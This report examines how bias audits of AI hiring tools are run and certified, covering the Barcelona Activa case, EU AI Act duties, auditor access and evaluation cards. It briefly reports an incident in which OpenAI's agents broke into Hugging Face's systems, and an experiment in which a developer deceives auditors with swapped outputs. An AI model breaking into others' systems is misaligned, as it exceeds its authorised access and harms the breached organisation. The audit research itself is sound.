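Experiments by Zhou and colleagues show why it matters how hard an audit searches for weaknesses. In simulations with a hidden weakness in chemistry questions, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed the faulty system. The system did pass that audit, but Zhou and colleagues warn that people may take the result as evidence of general robustness. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could establish it with 15 to 25 cases. In a test on a real program that extracts social information from medical notes, the program agreed with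 human readers 88% of the time overall, above the floor of 83%. Agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

Bias audits as people now run them don't meet the theorem's conditions.

| What the theorem assumes | What bias audits usually do |
|---|---|
| The auditor searches for the worst subgroup and would eventually find it | Calculate results for a fixed list of groups, as under New York's Local Law 144 |
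| The search budget grows without limit | Stop at a fixed sample, which was 12 to 40 items for the tests that Guey and colleagues ran |
| Cases come from the target population | Use invented résumés, written questions or other employers' applicants |
| The system behaves in the same way throughout | Leave the certificate or score in circulation after an update |

Even an audit that met all four would leave some groups out. If the guarantee covers only groups that make up at least 5% of the population, it excludes the average one of the 1,024 combinations, which makes up 0.1%. Real audits also have limited budgets, and the theorem doesn't specify how large a budget is enough for a given product. When test cases are invented, Zhou and colleagues advise taking a pass to mean only that the auditor found no failure in the population as the case-writer imagined it.

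The theorem also concerns a floor on performance, not a gap between groups. If every large subgroup gets at least 85% accuracy, no two can differ in accuracy by more than 15 points. But measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answer in each case, and the floor doesn't limit differences in selection rates. An employer with years of its own records and a reliable judgement of who was qualified could come closest to this kind of audit.

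### The process around the tool

A certificate for a tool covers only part of what happens to an applicant. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the whole hiring process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, which finds candidates for employers with a search platform from the company TalentClue. The records covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022. The process had seven stages:

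1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst runs the search on TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns the matching profiles.
6. The analyst reviews them and picks a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people and makes the final choice.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlisting rates look much less equal when broken down by job type.

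| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Among people aged 46 to 55, women's rate was 0.77 times men's. The process also matched women to lower-paid vacancies than it did men in 15 of 20 sectors. People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, did not appear in the records. Non-binary candidates had a shortlisting rate of 3.5%, compared with 11.9% for men. Because there were only 285 records for non-binary candidates, Galdón-Clavell treats that result as indicative.

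Galdón-Clavell argues that the system would have passed as non-discriminatory in an audit limited to overall selection rates, such as the one New York requires. This argument conflates what an audit covers with how finely it breaks down the results. The overall hiring figure measures the outcome of the entire process rather than testing the tool. The audit found most of the disparities by breaking outcomes down by salary, hours and age, and an audit of the tool alone could have used some of the same breakdowns.

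Other findings really were out of reach of a tool-only audit. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and the agency kept no record of whether they did. A test of the search engine might have found only that its filters worked correctly. Analysts also left no record of their keywords or their reasons for shortlisting someone. And no ratio calculated from the people in the records can reveal that older people are missing from them. (Galdón-Clavell allows that a fault in the dataset may explain their absence.)

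The audit couldn't establish which part of the process caused the gaps. It had no data on candidates' qualifications or experience, and 24% of the records didn't include gender. The evidence therefore supports neither blaming TalentClue nor certifying the platform as fair. Galdón-Clavell's organisation, Eticas, conducts audits like this one and would benefit if regulators required them more often.

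The Barcelona figures also show why a certificate needs an expiry date. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates fell from about 18% to 9% over the same period, which would have halved the gap even if the ratio between the two groups' rates had stayed the same. The gap shrank by more than half because that ratio also rose, from roughly 0.7 to nearly 0.9. A 2017 verdict, for or against, would have been badly out of date by 2022, even though Galdón-Clavell found no record of anyone retraining the model or deliberately intervening.

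### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has more features of a certification scheme than New York's law does. It classes software that sorts CVs for recruitment as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the stricter form of assessment, in which an outside organisation called a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and surveillance continues afterwards.

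Providers of hiring tools follow "internal control" rather than that stricter form, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. This procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", according to the fuller text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, so a vendor of hiring software will assess its own product. The vendor will have to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, unless it planned and documented the change beforehand, according to the German engineering association VDE.

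The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the Act, which obliges providers of high-risk systems to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. These providers could already process sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnic origin, where this was strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. This could help auditors in Europe with the missing group labels that weaken so many of New York's audits.

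Vendors of hiring tools don't have to meet the EU AI Act's high-risk rules yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026).

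One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A system that conforms to the EU's harmonised standards will be legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management. A later standard might include a bias test, and passing it could then carry legal weight, though the presumption would cover only compliance with particular requirements of the Act.

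None of these rules treats a benchmark score as proof of fairness. The bias duties concern a provider's practices and don't specify a score or an impact ratio. Galdón-Clavell notes that neither EU nor Spanish law has a numerical equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) defend this emphasis on process in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*. They argue that fairness depends on context, which the maker of a general-purpose model can't know in advance, so they avoid requiring fixed outcomes such as an 80% ratio. Instead, they would have makers study how their development choices affect fairness and disclose whom they supply. Companies that use the models would disclose information about their users and test for disparities. This approach seems right for a general-purpose model but is less convincing for a hiring tool, whose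 context is known, because a vendor could follow every required step and still sell a product with a large disparity.

### The access and independence a certifier needs

Neither Barcelona Activa, which was TalentClue's customer, nor the audit team could find out how the platform matched and ranked candidates or whether the company had tested it for fairness. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much such restrictions matter. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with differing gaps between two groups and had an automated auditor estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. When the auditor's own program was reasonably large, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifiers' internal workings cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Because a gap between groups is a property of a system's outputs, an auditor mainly needs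 enough outputs to estimate it.

Access mattered much more when the developer might cheat. In a second experiment, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at spotting this, however many queries they made. Seeing the model's raw scores and internal layers raised the AUC from 0.50 to roughly 0.7 on average. These were small artificial classifiers with five inputs each, so the figures won't carry over to commercial products. But they suggest that certifiers who rely on a vendor's answers need a way to confirm the answers are genuine, perhaps by running the product themselves.

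Companies resist giving outsiders this access because it can expose trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off in which evaluators embedded in a company see more than outside auditors but are less independent. Their example is the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A vendor could impose the same terms on a bias audit.

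Funding can also limit an audit. According to the paper, funding restricted the Barcelona study to bias and fairness, so it did not assess privacy or governance. A vendor that chooses and pays its own certifier has even more influence, because it can switch certifiers after a failure. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor in New York with no published failures. A certifier could address the suspicion that it passes vendors to keep their business by publishing its refusals as well as its certificates.

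A certifier with adequate access and real independence could reasonably sign a limited declaration now. It might state that, among one employer's applicants for US sales jobs in 2027, version 3.1 of a screening tool kept the impact ratio for women and men within a published tolerance. The certificate would lapse at the next release or after a year. Because even a high benchmark score would not be enough, the certifier would need the employer's complete records for the period and an interval estimate for the ratio that lies inside the tolerance.

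## Writing an evaluation card that states valid and invalid claims

Even if a certifier limits its declaration to one employer, one kind of job and one year, a vendor can still advertise the system as "certified fair". An evaluation card can make that harder by presenting the result alongside the method used and the conclusions the result doesn't support.

### From model cards to evaluation cards

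*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes that developers publish a one- to two-page record with every trained model, covering its intended use, the test data, the metrics and the results for each group and combination of groups. To show why combinations matter, the paper describes a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company couldn't be discriminating against Black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people as factory workers. But the secretaries were all white and the factory workers were all men.

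Mitchell and colleagues also wanted a section on out-of-scope uses, modelled on the warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). They hoped the cards would help buyers compare models. But two bias scores can differ because of the prompts, the sample or the treatment of refusals, and a model card describes these in much less detail than it describes the model. Three newer designs concentrate on the testing.

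In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) ask auditors to report who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors should also justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of the evidence. The audit card includes "obsolescence criteria", the events that would make the findings out of date.

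Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive) on each part of the card. The average was 0.86. Seven reports disclosed the evaluators' access or resources, only three gave any details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and none stated what would make its findings obsolete. The scores measure openness rather than quality, so an auditor who admitted that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, would get full marks for that part. The card also leaves technical details to guides for each kind of test, so an auditor could complete it, including who paid for the audit, without explaining what happened to applicants who left the sex field blank.

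**Fairness Cards** fill that gap for generative models. Vladimirova and colleagues, whose audits of one Qwen model gave opposite verdicts with different prompts, propose eight mandatory fields:

1. The model and system, including how the product differs from the underlying model
2. The intended use and the uses that are out of scope
3. The harms the test covers, and whose view of harm it adopts
4. The protected attributes and at least the pairwise combinations of the main ones
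5. The protocol, including prompts, settings, repeat runs and treatment of refusals
6. The metrics and decision rules, with reasons for any threshold
7. The measures taken to reduce bias, and what they cost in other respects
8. The plan for monitoring the system and updating the card

None of the eight covers who chose or paid the auditor. Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge that the cards don't solve the problem of unfair decisions about jobs or credit. Their completed card for the Qwen audit rules out its use for hiring and any claim about other Qwen versions.

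That card is precise about its prompts, settings and word lists, but it marks the job-applicant prompts as "flagged" without giving an interval. The result was too close to the threshold to be conclusive.

**Evaluation Cards** cover scores that other people have already published. They come from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people who work on AI evaluation. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, describe a program that has collected 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (the paper's main text puts the number of results at 101,955). It traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH leads to a version called MATH-500, the advanced questions within it and accuracy as the metric. The program then adds four signals:

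- **Reproducibility:** whether the published settings are enough to rerun the test
- **Completeness:** how much of a 28-field description of the benchmark is available
- **Provenance:** whether the developer or an independent party reported the score, and what risks the benchmark carries
- **Comparability:** whether scores from different set-ups or organisations diverge by more than 5%

Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the evaluation. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark. The developers had published none of the settings needed for a rerun, and the outsiders had published 16.6% of them on average. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than a set threshold.

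The signals are crude. For ordinary tests, reproducibility requires only two settings, and the comparability threshold doesn't account for chance. The completeness score measures whether information is present, not how good it is. The collection contains benchmark scores rather than employers' hiring records, so it can't replace a card for an audit of real decisions.

### Stating what a result does not support

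The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* lists statements that officials can and can't responsibly make. They can say what share of a model's results is fully documented as of a stated date, and that the collection has no fairness test for a model. They can't call a model the safest or top-ranked, because the collection "does not certify or rank", and they can't treat a missing value as a low score.

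The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* explains the principle behind this advice. The Coalition never estimates a missing value and treats an empty field as "a claim not made". That is a good rule, but some fields are probably empty because the program failed to find information that the benchmarks' makers had published. The median completeness score across the 635 benchmarks was 10.7%, and only 211 of them had a matching record in the Coalition's main source of benchmark descriptions.

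*The Moving Target*, a study of how scores shift between model releases, has a table that sorts claims into supported, suggestive and not audited. Fan and colleagues list four claims as supported, including the advice to retest each materially new release and to record the exact version and test date on model cards. The "suggestive" category includes using ranking stability as a further diagnostic. The "not audited" category includes a fixed retesting schedule, legal thresholds, and any extension to closed commercial models, larger models or the benchmarks' original protocols.

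The middle category is useful in a bias audit too. An auditor might use it for a gap among older women that appears in the data but whose interval includes zero. Without that category, the auditor would have to present the gap as a finding or leave it out.

Tomar goes further and pairs each of the nine items in the proposed audit report with a likely misreading. One item is which group is worst off and how often that changes between runs. In Tomar's census models, one method of reducing disparities often narrowed a gap by race or sex while making things worse for some group defined by both. In 73% of these cases, the worst-off group differed from the one under the ordinary model. Rerunning the ordinary model with a new random seed also changed the worst-off group 58% of the time, leaving only about 15 of the 73 percentage points to explain. A reader who saw only the 73% figure might conclude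 that the method had shifted the harm from one group to another.

A program can enforce some of these limits. Li built ScopeCard to check what a benchmark ranking describes. The user supplies the benchmark's files, the rules of the test, and a list of everything the benchmark is meant to represent. ScopeCard then calculates what share of that list the benchmark leaves out and how different the missing part would have to be to reverse a comparison.

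The calculation is easy to apply to hiring. Suppose tool A makes the right decision 2 percentage points more often than tool B in an audit that left out 40% of applicants. Let *c* be the number of points by which A's lead is smaller among the people left out. Then:

A's lead among all applicants = 2 − 0.4*c*

The lead disappears when *c* is 2/0.4, or 5 points, which means that A trails B by 3 points among the people left out. An auditor can calculate this break-even point without results for those people, but needs their results to find out whether A's lead disappears. The method works for measures that are averages over cases, such as the share of correct decisions, but doesn't apply directly to an impact ratio.

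If the full list is unavailable, ScopeCard reports the missing share as undetermined. This happened with three of the ten benchmarks Li audited. The other seven left out between 20% and 99.97% of the units they were built from. Li also gave the program 27 sets of mismatched, empty or contradictory inputs, and it refused or warned as intended every time. Only internal users have tried it so far.

### A completed card

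The card below is invented, as are the audit tool, vendors, retailer and all figures. GapMeter is a monitoring program that calculates impact ratios from an employer's records and applies Huang and Hooker's three-verdict rule.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To check whether vendor A's screening tool, version 4.0, advanced women and men at similar rates for one retailer's US store jobs. Not for comparing vendors, certifying the tool or judging individual complaints. |
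| Auditor | An outside firm that the retailer chose and paid a fixed fee. The firm saw every decision but not the tool's workings. |
| Protocol | GapMeter 1.2 counted each applicant once and compared the shares who advanced to interview. On 15 January 2027, before seeing any data, the retailer set a tolerance of 0.80 to 1.25 and chose a 90% interval. |
| Groups | Women and men, as applicants described themselves. |
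| Window | 1 to 31 March 2027, the only month examined so far. |
| Result | 444 of 2,000 women (22.2%) and 600 of 2,000 men (30.0%) advanced. The impact ratio was 0.74. |
| Uncertainty | The 90% interval is 0.68 to 0.81. It crosses the edge of the tolerance, so the verdict is inconclusive. |
| Missing data | Another 300 applicants did not state their sex, and 75 of them advanced. Including them could put the ratio anywhere from 0.61 to 0.93. |
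| Not reported | Applicants' experience and qualifications; error rates; results by race, age, disability or any combination of groups. |
| Audit tool's record | With 2,000 women and 2,000 men, GapMeter returned "fail" for 78% of test datasets with a planted ratio of 0.70. With 200 of each, it did so for 19%. |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or earlier if the vendor updates the tool, the retailer changes the cut-off or the retailer uses the tool for other jobs. |

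The card needs both the interval, which allows for chance among the 4,000 people who stated their sex, and the range for missing data, which allows for the 300 who didn't. If the 75 of those 300 who advanced were all men and the other 225 all women, the ratio of women's advancement rate to men's would be (444/2,225)/(675/2,075), or about 0.61. If the 75 were all women and the 225 all men, it would be (519/2,075)/(600/2,225), or about 0.93. These are the ends of the range, and both are below 1, so women advanced less often than men that March however the 300 divided between women and men.

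The expiry date doesn't make the March figures false. It ends their use as evidence of how the tool behaves now.

Adding a combined group, such as Black women, would require data on each applicant's race and enough people in the group for a useful confidence interval. Until then, a buyer can see from the "not reported" entry that the audit has not tested for the risk in the General Motors case.

### Claims to make and claims to avoid

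A list of forbidden conclusions is easier to use when each one stands beside the nearest claim that the evidence does support.

| Supported by the card | Not supported | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "In March, on these 4,000 applications, the ratio was 0.74, with a 90% interval of 0.68 to 0.81." | "The vendor discriminates everywhere." | The records cover one employer, one kind of job and one month. The auditor had no data on experience, so the gap may partly reflect who applied. |
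| "The audit did not settle whether the ratio is within the tolerance." | "The vendor is fair, because its tool did not fail." | An inconclusive verdict is not a pass, and the audit covered only sex. |
| "This audit did not test vendor B's tool." | "Vendor A beats vendor B, whose last audit showed a ratio of 0.70." | The two ratios come from different applicants and jobs. |
| "With 2,000 women and 2,000 men, GapMeter fails 78% of test datasets with a planted ratio of 0.70." | "GapMeter is 78% accurate." | The rate depends on the size of the disparity and the number of applicants. |
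| "GapMeter usually misses a ratio of 0.70 when only 200 women and 200 men apply." | "GapMeter did not fail the small employer, so its hiring is fine." | At that size, the tool returns "fail" for only 19% of such datasets. |

A campaigner is as likely to make the first unsupported claim as a vendor is to make the second. New evidence could justify narrower versions of some of these claims. For example, audits of a random sample of the vendor's customers, with data on applicants' qualifications, could support a claim about its customers in general. The claim "The vendor is fair" would still need a definition of fairness.

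### Claims about the audit tool

The last two rows concern GapMeter itself, and to support such claims its developer needs datasets with a known disparity. The developer can create them by drawing applicants at random from records in which 30% of both women and men advanced, then changing each woman's pass to a rejection with 30% probability. This makes the true ratio 0.70, although the ratio in each dataset will vary by chance. The tool's detection rate is the share of these datasets that get the verdict "fail".

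These are the rates to expect for GapMeter, calculated from the usual formula for the interval.

| Planted ratio | 2,000 women and 2,000 men | 200 women and 200 men |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 3% | 4% |
| 0.74 | 42% | 12% |
| 0.70 | 78% | 19% |
| 0.60 | More than 99% | 46% |

The ratio of 0.81 is within the tolerance, so a "fail" at that ratio is a false alarm. The second row helps readers interpret the retailer's inconclusive verdict, since it shows that an audit of this size would return "fail" less than half the time if the true ratio were 0.74.

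Even when an audit method has a low false-alarm rate, a large share of its "fail" verdicts can be wrong. Suppose GapMeter checks 100 large employers, of which 10 have a true ratio of 0.70 and 90 have a true ratio of 0.81. On average, it will correctly fail about 8 of the 10, wrongly fail about 3 of the 90, correctly pass about 7 of the 90, and return "inconclusive" for the rest. The wrong verdicts make up only 3% of all audits, but roughly one in six of the definite verdicts and about a quarter of the "fail" verdicts. Ceross and Zhu therefore recommend that people who validate an audit method report its errors both as a share of all audits and as a share of the conclusive ones.

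Planted disparities are also simpler than real ones. In the test above, every woman faces the same extra risk of rejection. A real tool might reject only women with career breaks, or only those who apply for management jobs, and an overall ratio could hide this. The card should therefore report the detection rate together with the size of the planted disparity and how the developer planted it.

### Whether people complete, read and obey cards

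*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) found model cards for 993 of the top 1,000 models on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of all models on the site, and their median length was about 238 words.

Model cards often lack the parts that would limit a claim. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined about 32,000 cards and found that developers had filled in the limitations section in 17.4% of them and the evaluation section in 15.4%. Cards for the most popular models may be more complete. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards, though that is a tiny sample. These studies all looked at model cards, and nobody seems to have counted how often auditors complete cards for bias audits.

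There is some evidence that people understand the cards they are given. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) collected 235 responses from developers, compliance experts and members of the public, who did tasks with either a card or a full report on an AI system's risks and benefits. Those with the card worked faster and gave better answers. Developers rated the card's usability at 67 out of 100 and the report's at 59. Some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions. *MetaGAI* (2026) also cites a 2022 study in which interactive model cards helped users understand how a model behaves.

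These studies don't show whether a busy buyer would open the card. The ten experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed thought auditors use evaluation reports more than policymakers do, because policymakers lack the time and technical knowledge to read them closely. Interviewees liked Evaluation Cards, but Reuel and colleagues have not yet run a systematic usability study. Tomar hasn't tested the nine-item report with regulators or procurement staff either.

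There is even less evidence that people follow the limits stated on a card. None of these studies tracked whether people who had read "not for comparing vendors" compared vendors anyway.

A US rule finalised in late 2023 required developers of certified health-record software to disclose 31 facts about each AI tool, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, from the federal office for health information technology (ONC), proposes dropping these "model card" requirements entirely. ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit and the White House's policy of deregulation, according to the law firm Reed Smith. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. The change was still a proposal in August 2026.

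Compulsory evaluation cards may lead to better decisions, but their supporters have little evidence of this to weigh against the cost of producing the cards.

### Objections to cards

Critics worry that companies will fill in every field of a card and carry on as before. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how complete a model's card was and how well the model performed, so a complete card is poor evidence of a good product. Reuel and colleagues try to avoid rewarding form-filling by giving no grades, pass marks or completeness rankings. Yet the Coalition's website gives each model a badge showing the percentage of its results that are fully documented, such as 36%, and a vendor could easily use those badges to rank models.

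Cards also take time that auditors could spend on testing, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge. Tomar thinks the nine items add little work because most of them come from choices and results the auditor already has, plus one rerun with a different seed. GapMeter could likewise fill in much of its card automatically, but a person would still need to complete the fields on payment, purpose and expiry.

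A related worry is that a standard form makes a contested judgement look like a neutral fact. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that their card standardises disclosure but leaves the definition of fairness open, so that readers can see disagreements. This answers the objection only if the card gives the reasons for the choices made. The retailer's card gives a ratio of 0.74 but not the retailer's reason for choosing selection rates over error rates. A sentence giving that reason would help readers more than a more precise ratio.

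Selective disclosure is harder to deal with, because every line of a card can be true while the card as a whole misleads. An auditor could publish a card for only the best month or the most flattering prompts. Readers would notice an empty field, but they couldn't tell from the card that the auditor had run other tests and left them out. The best remedy is to register the protocol publicly before collecting any data. Evaluation Cards have a field for a link to the registration, but Reuel and colleagues found it empty for every benchmark. Registration also wouldn't stop an auditor from lying about the results. To address that problem, Staufer and colleagues look to the formal scrutiny and occasional legal action that other industries rely on.

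People may also skip the warnings. *What's documented in AI?* found disclaimers such as "not intended for production" in 11.6% of completed limitations sections overall, but in about 89% of those in the top 100 model cards. A disclaimer that common does little to help a buyer choose between popular models.

Specific warnings are more likely to be useful. "Do not use this ratio to compare vendor A with vendor B, because the applicants differ" names a mistake the reader may be about to make and gives the reason. Evaluation Cards have a summary mode that describes technical gaps in plain sentences, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A buyer can also write the limits into the contract, for example by requiring the vendor to quote the ratio only with its dates, interval and verdict. An auditor could easily test whether specific wording works better by showing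 20 procurement officers the card without the table of claims, reading them the ten claims in random order and counting how many they sort correctly.
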